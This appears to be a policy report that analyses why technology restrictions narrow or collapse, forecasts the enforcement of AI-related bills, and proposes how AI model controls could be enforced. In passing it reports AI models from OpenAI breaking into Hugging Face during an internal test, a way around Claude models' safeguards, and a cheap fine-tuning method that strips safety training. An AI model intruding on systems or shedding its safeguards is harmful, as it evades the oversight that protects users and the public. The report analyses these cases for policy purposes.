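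Agencies often miss statutory deadlines by a long way. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites an average overrun of 386 days, and 508 days for significant rules. The Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 rules within a year, but agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. Wu notes that Congress may also set deadlines that no agency could meet.

Agencies do better with deadlines set by courts than with those set by Congress. They met nearly 80% of roughly 600 court deadlines. Most of these applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, so part of the difference may come from which agencies were involved. But Atherley also compared the two kinds of deadline within each of six offices, and five did better with the court deadlines.

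According to *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, congressional deadlines speed agencies up modestly. Agencies are also more likely to issue interim final rules when they face such deadlines, so a tight deadline can delay the argument over scope until after firms have started to comply.

### Copying, control points and substitutes

Nine features of a restriction might predict whether it narrows, and the most popular explanation is ease of copying. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that one country is unlikely to contain such models, and that limits push users towards unsupervised suppliers. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) goes further, arguing that attackers can extract training data and parameters even from a hosted model, using only its answers.

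The United States gave up the AI Diffusion Rule and reversed the H20 letter even though nobody can copy an AI chip over the Internet. As with Netscape's 40-bit browser, ease of copying does not explain why officials drop a rule that companies are obeying.

The number of control points matters less than who holds them. Russia's many network operators could not block Telegram in 2018 because the app kept moving to new addresses. China also relied on many power companies and local officials to stop cryptocurrency mining, but they could cut off a site without its owner's cooperation. When India banned TikTok, Apple, Google and TikTok itself complied within about a day.

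A single control point also makes a restriction easy to lift. The H20 letter and the orders against ChatGPT, X and the two Claude models each depended mainly on one company. All four largely stopped the targeted product and ended within 100 days. Officials could end each by dealing with that company, without consulting the many parties whose consent Pressman and Wildavsky counted in their Oakland study.

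Substitutes make export restrictions harder to sustain and bans on foreign apps easier to sustain. In the 1990s, American software companies could tell officials that foreign competitors would take their sales, which helped to loosen the encryption rules. After India banned TikTok, its users had Instagram's short videos within days. By contrast, the judge who blocked the US ban on WeChat in 2020 stressed that Chinese speakers had no replacement for it.

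For AI models, the substitutes are improving but incomplete. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The test simulated an attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. On average the best American models completed 28.5 of them, while Kimi K3 managed 17. Its release cannot be the reason the Commerce Department lifted its limits on the Claude models, because it came 16 days after they were lifted.

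### Industry cost and legal instrument

Companies that faced large losses opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, the hacking-tools proposal and the H20 letter, and all three narrowed or collapsed. The studies of comments and OMB meetings are consistent with this pattern. But BIS tightened the chip limits in 2023 even though their cost falls mainly on Nvidia, which reportedly had about $5 billion in orders from Chinese companies. The affiliates rule spread its cost across every exporter that had to trace its customers' owners, and it collapsed under pressure from China.

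Industry seems to have the most influence while officials are drafting a restriction, because officials need technical information that only the companies have. Opposition may reduce that influence. Haeder and Yackee expected OMB to change rules less when rival groups lobbied, because any concession would anger someone, but their direct test gave no clear result. Nvidia faces opposition in Congress, where members of both parties want stricter limits.

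The legal instrument is a better predictor of when a restriction will narrow than of whether it will. Letters, emergency orders and interim final rules reach companies before anyone can bargain over the text, so any narrowing comes later. Proposed rules and bills go through months of comment first, and what remains usually lasts longer. Officials may also choose a letter because they are in a crisis or a negotiation, then withdraw it when that ends. In that case, their reason for sending the letter explains the reversal, and a slower instrument would not have prevented it.

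A restriction can remain in law without being enforced. Congress passed the 2024 TikTok law and the Supreme Court upheld it, but President Trump suspended its enforcement by executive order. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 555 days after the Commerce Department stopped applying it.

### Courts, elections, allies and staff

Courts stopped the 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat and cut back the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and a judge both imposed and lifted Brazil's restriction. Courts did not decide the outcome of any other restriction in the table. Their indirect effect is probably larger. Agencies answer detailed comments because a judge may later check whether they did, which favors companies that can afford to write such comments.

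Changes of government end many unfinished rules. For *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008), O'Connell built a database of American rulemaking from 1983 to 2003 and found that some agencies withdrew more proposals after control of Congress changed than after a new president arrived. Hours after George W. Bush's inauguration in 2001, the White House told agencies to withdraw rules they had not yet published and to freeze published rules that had not taken effect. A rule is therefore most exposed after it is published but before it starts. The AI Diffusion Rule was in that period for its first 115 days under President Trump.

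*Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies hurry to lock in a rule when the political climate is favourable and wait when it is not. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses laws from 1995 to 2014, similarly argues that majorities in Congress want rules finished before they lose power.

An election does not always undo a restriction, though. Bush kept the Clinton administration's efficiency standards for washing machines, and the 2022 chip limits stayed in place after the president who introduced them left office. Of the 11 restrictions that became binding within a week, seven were later ended or suspended, each by the government, court or regulator that had imposed it.

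The evidence on allied support is mixed. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. But they measured whether the target gave way, which may not happen even when a government enforces a sanction strictly. An agreement among 41 countries on hacking tools committed the United States to a faulty definition that it could not fix without the others' consent. India acted alone and enforced its ban almost fully. Allied support matters most when buyers could otherwise get the product from allies, as with chipmaking machines. BIS secured Japanese and Dutch cooperation on those machines by exempting both countries from some of its limits.

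A shortage of enforcement staff may help explain the smuggling of AI chips and the slow start of the EU's AI Office. It does not explain how India's ban or the Claude directive turned out, because companies carried those out themselves. Inspectors matter much more when thousands of resellers can break a rule than when two app stores can apply it. Atherley's data also suggest that the number of tasks is a poor measure of the burden on agencies. Agencies met more than 70% of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35% of their 180 deadlines in 2011, probably because many of the 2011 rules came from Dodd-Frank and the 2010 health reform and were unusually complex.

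### What closes a gap later

Some restrictions widen again after narrowing. BIS closed two gaps in its chip limits by covering Nvidia's redesigned chips in 2023 and rented computing power in 2026. China's internet regulator softened its draft AI rules, then applied the final version to hundreds more services each year.

Visible workarounds have the clearest record of prompting changes to a restriction. Nvidia announced the A800 openly in November 2022, and BIS moved to ban it about 11 months later. But officials can also leave a known workaround open for years. BIS decided in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its rules, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for four years after the first chip limits. In 1997 volunteers openly scanned PGP's source code from printed books, and the government loosened its encryption rules the next year.

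Scandals seem to affect the timing of restrictions more than their content. The Megaspeed affair may have hastened the remote-access rule, which officials were already preparing. The 1997 reports of American computers in Russian weapons laboratories led Congress to slow, but not stop, the rise in export thresholds.

New evidence of harm can produce a very fast response, as when officials learned of a way around the Claude models' safeguards and imposed a restriction that lasted 18 days. Evidence can also go unused until someone forces an agency to act, as in a case Atherley describes. In 1993 a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the US workplace safety regulator to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. The regulator started work on a rule but let it stall. A lawsuit filed in 1997 over the delay failed, but another succeeded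 in 2002. The regulator then met both deadlines in the resulting settlement and finished the rule by early 2006.

That route is open only to people with a right to sue. Exporters can ask a court to strike down a rule, but it is much harder to find anyone who can ask for stricter enforcement. The shareholders challenging the TikTok suspensions face the objection that they lack this right. Most gaps in export controls therefore close only if the agency can amend its own rule and the government still wants the restriction. In 2026 BIS knew of large-scale diversion but added no company to its Entity List for eight months because the United States had a trade truce with China.

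### How far the comparison can be trusted

Twenty-two cases are too few to separate the effects of nine predictors that tend to occur together. The directive on the Claude models, for example, was a letter to one company about a product on that company's own servers, and it involved no allies, no court and no published reasons. Any of these features might explain why it ended so soon.

The cases in the table were also included because they were famous. Morgan and colleagues warn that early research on sanctions concentrated on disputes that had become prominent by dragging on without success, and concluded that sanctions did not work. The average duration is 2.4 years in their collection and 6.4 years in an older one that relied more on high-profile cases. The table probably exaggerates how often restrictions collapse in a similar way, since few people write about a routine change to a control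 list that takes effect as drafted.

Thirteen of the 22 restrictions are American, and one of the main patterns is weaker outside the United States. Drafters narrowed three of the four slow American restrictions that eventually took effect, but only one of the three elsewhere. The American count includes a 2018 case in which BIS only asked for ideas about emerging technologies, and without it the count falls to two of three. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla 2025) notes that the European Commission has taken comments at several stages of policymaking since 2016, and that China promised to consult on trade rules when it joined the World Trade Organization. Lobbying could therefore shape texts there as it does in Washington, but the American studies cannot establish that.

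Quick restrictions often ended early both in the United States, where three of six ended or were suspended within 100 days, and elsewhere, where three of five did. The evidence that businesses influence final texts and that agencies miss about half their deadlines comes from large samples that have little to do with technology, so the choice of famous cases cannot explain it.

A few cases can still refute the claim that one factor decides everything. The reversal of the H20 letter shows that a restriction can collapse even when nobody can copy the restricted goods, and the TikTok law shows that winning in court does not guarantee enforcement. The cases are too few and too different to show how much allied support or extra inspectors would have helped.

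## Forecasting whether an announced restriction will be enforced

An announced restriction can fail at several points, and a forecaster can estimate the risk at each. The announcement must lead to a binding text, the text must survive any lawsuit and take effect, and an agency must then apply it without waiving most of it.

### Multiplying the stages

The chance that a restriction gets through every stage is the product of *conditional probabilities*, the chances of passing each stage given that it has passed the earlier ones. Using conditional probabilities avoids the main weakness of Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, which treated approvals as independent. For example, a rule that has survived a court challenge is more likely to take effect than one that nobody has yet challenged.

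Suppose the US Commerce Department announces that American companies will need a licence to offer their most capable AI models to customers abroad. The forecaster wants to know whether, within two years, officials will refuse a licence or punish a violation under a rule that still covers at least half of the announced scope. Every number in the table is invented for illustration. The last two columns each change only one stage.

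| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far | Final answer if this stage is worse | Final answer if this stage is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text | 60% | 60% | 5% (at 30%) | 15% (at 90%) |
| Survival in court | 80% | 48% | 6% (at 50%) | 12% (at 95%) |
| Taking effect | 70% | 34% | 4% (at 30%) | 13% (at 90%) |
| First enforcement | 60% | 20% | 5% (at 30%) | 15% (at 90%) |
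| At least half the scope kept | 50% | 10% | 4% (at 20%) | 16% (at 80%) |

The forecast is 10%, even though each stage has at least even odds, because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together. Halving any one of them would halve the forecast. Raising the probability of a stage that is already likely adds little, so a forecaster learns most by studying the least likely stage. In this example, that means asking which exemptions the companies will request.

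Some facts change the probability of more than one stage. If the department sent the same demand by letter to the few companies that make such models, a binding text and an immediate start would both be almost certain. Setting both at 95% raises the final estimate from 10% to 22%.

Small errors also compound in a long chain. A forecaster whose estimate is ten percentage points too low at every stage gets 4%, less than half the original answer. Part of the chain can be checked against past cases. Of the 22 restrictions compared earlier, 11 bound nobody in their first week, and six of those 11 bound someone within two years. Excluding two of the six that were already laws when the count began leaves four of nine, or 44%, compared with 34% in the table. The table's invented figures may be slightly low, or famous restrictions may be more likely to become binding than obscure ones.

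### Base rates for bills and rules

When the announcement is a bill in Congress, the first stage is the easiest to check against a large record. *US Congress Legislature*, from the legislation-tracking service LegiScan, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, or 1.4%. Rogers (2025) counts 636 measures as passed in the same two years, a rate of 3.3%. Since Legis1 counts 274 new laws, the larger figure must include measures that never became law. A forecaster who used 3.3% as the chance of enactment would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

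The 118th Congress enacted the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The current Congress had enacted 101 of the 16,767 measures introduced by June 2026, 534 days into its term. Earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals between that point and the end of their terms. If this one does the same, it will enact about 200 laws, or roughly 1% of its bills.

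These rates understate the chance that a proposal will become law, because Congress often moves text from one bill into another. The TikTok law passed inside a larger package, so the separate bill that the House had approved a month earlier counts as a failure. The rates also include thousands of bills whose sponsors never expected a vote. A forecast for a bill with a committee hearing and sponsors from both parties should start above 1%.

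Proposed rules have no equally simple rate, because a draft rule, unlike a bill, does not expire when a Congress ends. The 2015 draft on hacking tools appeared dead for six years until BIS published a binding version. The share of proposals finalised would therefore depend heavily on how many years were allowed before counting. Atherley's finding that agencies met 47.4% of the deadlines Congress set them is only a partial substitute, because it measures whether rules were issued on time rather than whether they were ever issued.

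### What counts as a ban

The wording of a forecast can matter more than its probabilities. People bet large sums on whether the United States would ban TikTok, and who won depended on what counted as a ban under the contracts.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 79 cents implies a chance of about 79%. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, the main TikTok contract was on whether the app would be "banned for download and/or use by the majority of Americans" by 30 April 2025. A ban under federal law had to have "gone into effect", and a sale that satisfied the law would count as No.

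Kalshi, an American exchange, had filed its own definition of a ban with regulators two years earlier, in *Will TikTok be banned in the United States?* (2023). A prohibition had to take effect by the chosen date. Pressure on ByteDance to sell would not count, and neither would a bill that only let the Commerce Department ban apps. Kalshi also wrote that the 2020 order against TikTok would not have counted, because it never took effect. Kalshi later sold separate contracts on earlier stages. *Will the United States enact a TikTok divestiture law?* covered enactment, and *Will the court system uphold a ban against TikTok?* (2024) covered a lawsuit that ByteDance had not yet filed.

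Shortly before the US TikTok law took effect, prices implied a 79% chance of a ban on Polymarket and 89% on Kalshi (Patrick, *Prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi expect 79-89% chance of US TikTok ban*). After TikTok shut down for 14 hours and Trump promised not to enforce the law, Polymarket's contract settled as Yes, and many people who had bet on No were furious.

DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market's call on TikTok closure in US* describes the dispute. Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to UMA, whose token holders vote in secret and pay a penalty if they are in the minority. Voters who defended the result argued that the law was in force whether or not it was enforced, just as jaywalking is illegal even where the police ignore it. Critics replied that TikTok had shut itself down before the law began, that the government had done nothing, and that an unenforced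 ban had not gone into effect. Some also alleged, without evidence, that large token holders had bet on the outcome they voted for.

The voters' reading was better because the contract required a law in effect and never mentioned enforcement. A ban on downloads alone also counted, and Apple and Google had removed the app to comply with the law (Fortune, 2025). The 79% forecast was accurate for the contract, but it badly misled anyone who took it as the chance that Americans would lose TikTok for long.

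Polymarket tried to fix the wording in its next contract, which would resolve to Yes if a ban became "legally enforceable" between 22 January and 30 April 2025. A lapse of Trump's suspension without a sale would count, even if the government then did nothing (Struct). Trump signed a second suspension the day before the first ran out, and the last trades put the chance of Yes at about 0.1%. The two contracts covered the same law and app and had the same end date, but they pointed to opposite answers.

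The problem also arises outside technology. The law firm Steptoe describes how Polymarket and Kalshi disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, where she danced and mouthed the words without a microphone. Polymarket decided that she had, while Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasting sites asked several other questions about TikTok, each tied to a different stage. Three were on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without betting. *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale* resolved as Yes for the period before 2025, when the law had passed but did not yet bind anyone. *Will TikTok still be available in the United States* covered the end of 2025, and *Will TikTok become available in the US* (2025) covered the app's return to both stores. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting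 site, asked whether ByteDance would announce an agreement to sell.

One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned for download or use by 30 April 2025 (Polymarket) | 79% | Yes | 0.04 |
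| In both app stores before 5 April 2025 (Metaculus) | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Sale agreement announced before 19 September 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Available at the end of 2025 and still owned from an adversary country (Metaculus) | 82% | Yes | 0.03 |

Three of the four forecasts were good. The bad one depended on whether Apple and Google would trust a promise not to enforce the restriction, and forecasters could not see the Justice Department letters that probably settled the question.

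The outcome of the Good Judgment forecast also nearly depended on wording. Three days before the deadline, the site ruled that a "framework" for a sale was not an "agreement". ByteDance reached an agreement that December.

Four questions about a single app cannot show how well people forecast technology policy. The crowds were also small, with 22 people answering one Metaculus question and 30 the other. The evidence is consistent with the view that forecasters do well when a question is about a public, dated event, and worse when it depends on private assurances.

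### The opposite mistake

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two Claude models on the day a government letter arrived, although the government had not signaled the restriction in any speech or draft. Anyone who had inferred from TikTok that announced bans are rarely enforced would have been wrong in this case.

Eleven of the 22 restrictions compared earlier bound someone within a week. Giving each a 10% chance of doing so would have produced a Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance (lower scores are better). The list favours dramatic cases, so the true share of fast restrictions is probably lower than half, but it would have to be below about 30% for the 10% forecast to score better.

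A restriction can take effect quickly when officials already have the legal power and the recipient can carry out the order itself. Letters to single companies and court orders to network operators usually meet both conditions. An interim final rule takes effect quickly only if its compliance date is early. Statutes and proposed rules are slow because the legal power or the definitions do not yet exist.

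Legislation is slow to pass, but it can authorize restrictions that take effect quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from a Democratic and a Republican member of the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. The bill is about as likely to pass as any other. If it passes, a forecaster should expect orders under it to bind within hours.

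How quickly a restriction takes effect and how long it lasts need separate forecasts, because six of the 11 fast restrictions ended within 100 days. Based on that record, a new letter to an AI company would have a nearly 100% chance of being binding this week and about a 45% chance of still being binding in the spring.

### Three proposals in December 2026

The table applies the staged method to three live proposals, with the end of 2028 as the deadline. The percentages are judgements that start from the base rates above, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve them.

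| Proposal | Enacted or agreed | Binding rule in force | Enforced with at least half the announced scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Narrower ban on recursive self-improvement | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Manchester Compact | 40% | 3% | 1% |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written rules, and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and noted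 that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Bernie Sanders' proposed superintelligence ban would also be hard to enforce in full. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate such research, so the ban would cover products already on sale. Companies would fight the list of traits harder than any other clause.

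If the bill ever passed, the pause would be the part most likely to stay in effect. Most restrictions weaken when an agency is slow, but this one would last until the new department was running, so hiring delays would prolong it. The forecast depends mostly on the President, whose veto Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A Republican co-sponsor, a committee hearing, or a new version without the list of traits would justify raising the forecast.

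**The ban on recursive self-improvement.** Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs and builds better AI, repeatedly. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that in September Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a temporary ban. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. The skinny bill's narrower aim and possible Republican votes are reasons to rate its chances above those of the broad bill.

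The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Anthropic and its competitors already use AI in their research, so a broad definition would stop their current work, while a narrow one might not apply to anything until it was too late. The first thing to check in any new text is whether it covers AI that assists human researchers or only AI that replaces them.

A milder bill may replace the ban. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track these capabilities without banning them. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a response to a July appeal by employees of AI companies. California's legislators similarly dropped a ban on dangerous models in favor of published safety frameworks. If the monitoring bill gathers sponsors while the ban has none, the forecast for the ban should fall, at least until the monitors report something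 alarming. The administration could also restrict a particular system by letter at any time, but the table does not count such restrictions.

**The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. None of them yet sets a threshold, a duty or a penalty.

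The forecast therefore depends on what counts as success. G20 leaders often endorse general principles, but the 40% estimate is for a joint text that names the Compact. Binding developers would then require national legislation. Britain, the Compact's sponsor, has put legislation second to international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it has no bill waiting. The United States took more than eight years to put into force the Wassenaar entry on hacking tools, which was also a voluntary agreement.

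Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. A small group of forecasters on Metaculus once put the chance of an AI treaty between those two countries at 1%, and the question resolved as No (Metaculus). A G20 text would require much less of them than a treaty, but their reluctance could leave it without anything specific.

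Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A standard with a numerical requirement, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, would be a reason to raise the second and third figures, as would a British bill introduced before the summit. A text that "encourages" developers to cooperate would be a reason to raise the first figure and lower the other two.

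## Designing AI model restrictions that can be enforced

The proposals now before Congress and the G20 are unlikely to succeed, partly because their sponsors have not settled what a developer would have to do. A government can restrict the chips used to train a model, the training itself, the stored weights, the model's release, access to a hosted version, or how people use it.

### Six control points

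| Control point | Who must comply | What an inspector can observe | Main cost | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers, factories, resellers, data centres | Sales records, serial numbers, machines on site | Lost sales, slower delivery to lawful buyers | A smuggled chip works for years, but nobody can copy it |
| Training runs | Developers and their data centres | Number of chips, power use, computing records | Delay and paperwork for each large run | Officials can still order the developer to lock up the finished model |
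| Stored weights | Companies that hold closed models | Security measures and access logs, but not secret copies | Guarded computers, slower research | Nobody can retrieve a stolen copy |
| Hosted access | The provider | Accounts, approximate locations, requests | Lost customers, interrupted work | The provider can cut off a user within hours |
| Release | The developer | Test results before release | Delay | The provider can withdraw a hosted model, but not open weights |
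| Use | Every user, including the developer | Mostly harm that has already happened | Policing millions of people | Punishment comes after the harm |

Large training runs are hard to hide. At the speed assumed earlier for California's threshold, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes three months on about 32,000 H100s, and the run is visible in the data centre's power use and computing records. Those records do not show what the finished model can do.

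Stored weights are much easier to hide. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the model fits on a portable hard drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in about six hours.

Hosted access is the easiest point to control, as the shutdown of Fable and Mythos showed, but cutting it off does lasting harm. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and France's president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

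Rules on use target harm directly, but they also have to cover developers' own use of their models. A rule on public releases would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in happened during an internal test.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A provider can stop a hosted model by turning off its servers. An open-weight model is a file on the user's own machine and runs without contacting its developer. If a government ordered Hugging Face to delete the file, new downloads from that site would stop, but every existing copy would still work. The developer could withdraw the licence, but that would matter only to users who follow the law, such as banks, and not to criminals. If a tester finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can fix the flaw for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot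 force users to replace their flawed copies.

Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the provider's customisation service for a closed model, so closed models are vulnerable too. But a provider can screen the examples that customers submit, which nobody can do when someone modifies an open model on a private computer.

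The largest open models still need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 35 H100s, which cost around $1.1 million to buy or $70 an hour to rent. A cloud company could refuse to run such a model, at least for customers who did not disguise it. Smaller models run on a laptop, where no company can block them, so a restriction on open weights has to take effect before release.

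### Drafting rules from the record

Past restrictions suggest seven drafting rules, each with a cost.

A restriction should depend on facts the firm already has, such as a customer's billing country, approximate location and, usually, the company behind a business account. The firm does not already know a user's nationality. If the June 2026 letter had barred connections from abroad, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable running for people in the United States. That rule would have missed foreign agents already in the country and anyone abroad using a VPN. Checking the identity of customers who want the most dangerous functions would catch more of them, and costs less than checking everyone. The Commerce Department took a step toward this approach on 26 June, when it exempted named partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the limits on Mythos.

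Thresholds need review on fixed dates, and reviewers must be able to raise or lower them. In the 1990s ordinary computers kept overtaking the export thresholds, so officials raised them. AI thresholds may have to fall, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. A threshold that combines several measures can exempt small firms even as the computing limit falls. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which California's law largely misses, but not if it spent only $300 million.

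The right amount of notice depends on whether buyers can stockpile. Chinese companies stocked up on memory chips before the December 2024 limits, so notice weakened that rule. Nobody can stockpile access to a hosted model, and a few days' warning in June would have let customers finish their work. The warning would also have given attackers a few more days, so an order could block the dangerous functions at once and the rest later. Notice is most harmful for open weights, because a developer can publish them the day before the rule starts.

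Congress should fund the testing staff before a testing requirement takes effect. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, to test each model before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would hold only for as many models as CAISI had the staff to test. Suppose five companies each release six covered models a year, and one team needs six weeks to test a model. Three teams working 48 weeks a year could test 24 of the 30 models, and the other six would be released untested. If the law instead made developers wait for the result, the same shortage would delay releases, and companies would have a reason to lobby for more testers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends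 at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

Officials should publish the criteria for a restriction, which they did not do for the Fable letter or the August testing framework. However, companies can design products to fall just under a published threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing the abilities it tests and the score that triggers a restriction, while keeping the test questions secret.

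Companies need a fast way to appeal restrictions. In California, Anthropic took 17 days to win a temporary suspension of the Pentagon's measures and 171 days to win a ruling. The limits on Fable lasted only 18 days, so a court would have been little help against them. Commerce Department officials who had not signed the letter could review a restriction in a few days, and the company could then go to a judge. A company might use the appeal to learn what the government knows about its model's weaknesses, but this would be a benefit if it then fixed them.

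An emergency order should also expire unless officials renew it with written reasons. BIS had to renew the 2020 control on satellite-image software every year, and did so twice. Expiry suits letters better than statutes, because a company can wait out a statute with an end date, and a government negotiating with China could offer to let a chip limit lapse, as it has done with the affiliates rule.

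### Verifying where chips are

Most of these rules concern hosted models, whose providers are easy to find. To enforce restrictions on chips, officials first have to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods under the bill: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

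Inspections are reliable but slow, and BIS has few inspectors. Company statements are easy to obtain, but smugglers can sign false ones. Signal timing could also be used to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs 30 milliseconds for the return trip. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Beijing.

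A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server to make the chip look farther away, but not nearer. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another machine near the server. A disconnected chip sends no reply, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as a warning, which would also flag lawful owners who keep their machines offline for security. Officials also can't tell from the signals who is using the chip remotely.

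The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. What they said privately is probably more reliable, because Nvidia had an interest in avoiding the requirements and no reason to exaggerate how easy they were to meet.

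The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved. In November, senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export control bills to that act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three, but drafters can still drop it or remove the signalling method, which would leave the easily falsified statements.

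### Competing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued instead for controls on the few companies that build the most capable models, through a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and that the government could block training runs as well as releases through a defined administrative process. Evaluators would work like bank examiners. Thresholds would be based on what a model can do rather than the computing used to train it, and states could pass stricter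 laws.

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). If a company finished such a model every six months, the 60-to-90-day wait would keep its newest model out of this work for between a third and a half of the time, and Anthropic's version would do so for about 8%. Outsiders cannot see whether engineers are obeying, so the speed limit depends on the evaluators. Rep. Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast AI is taking over AI research, according to his office.

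OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, asking for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Unlike Amodei, they did not mention a role for government or any enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many firms that make small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

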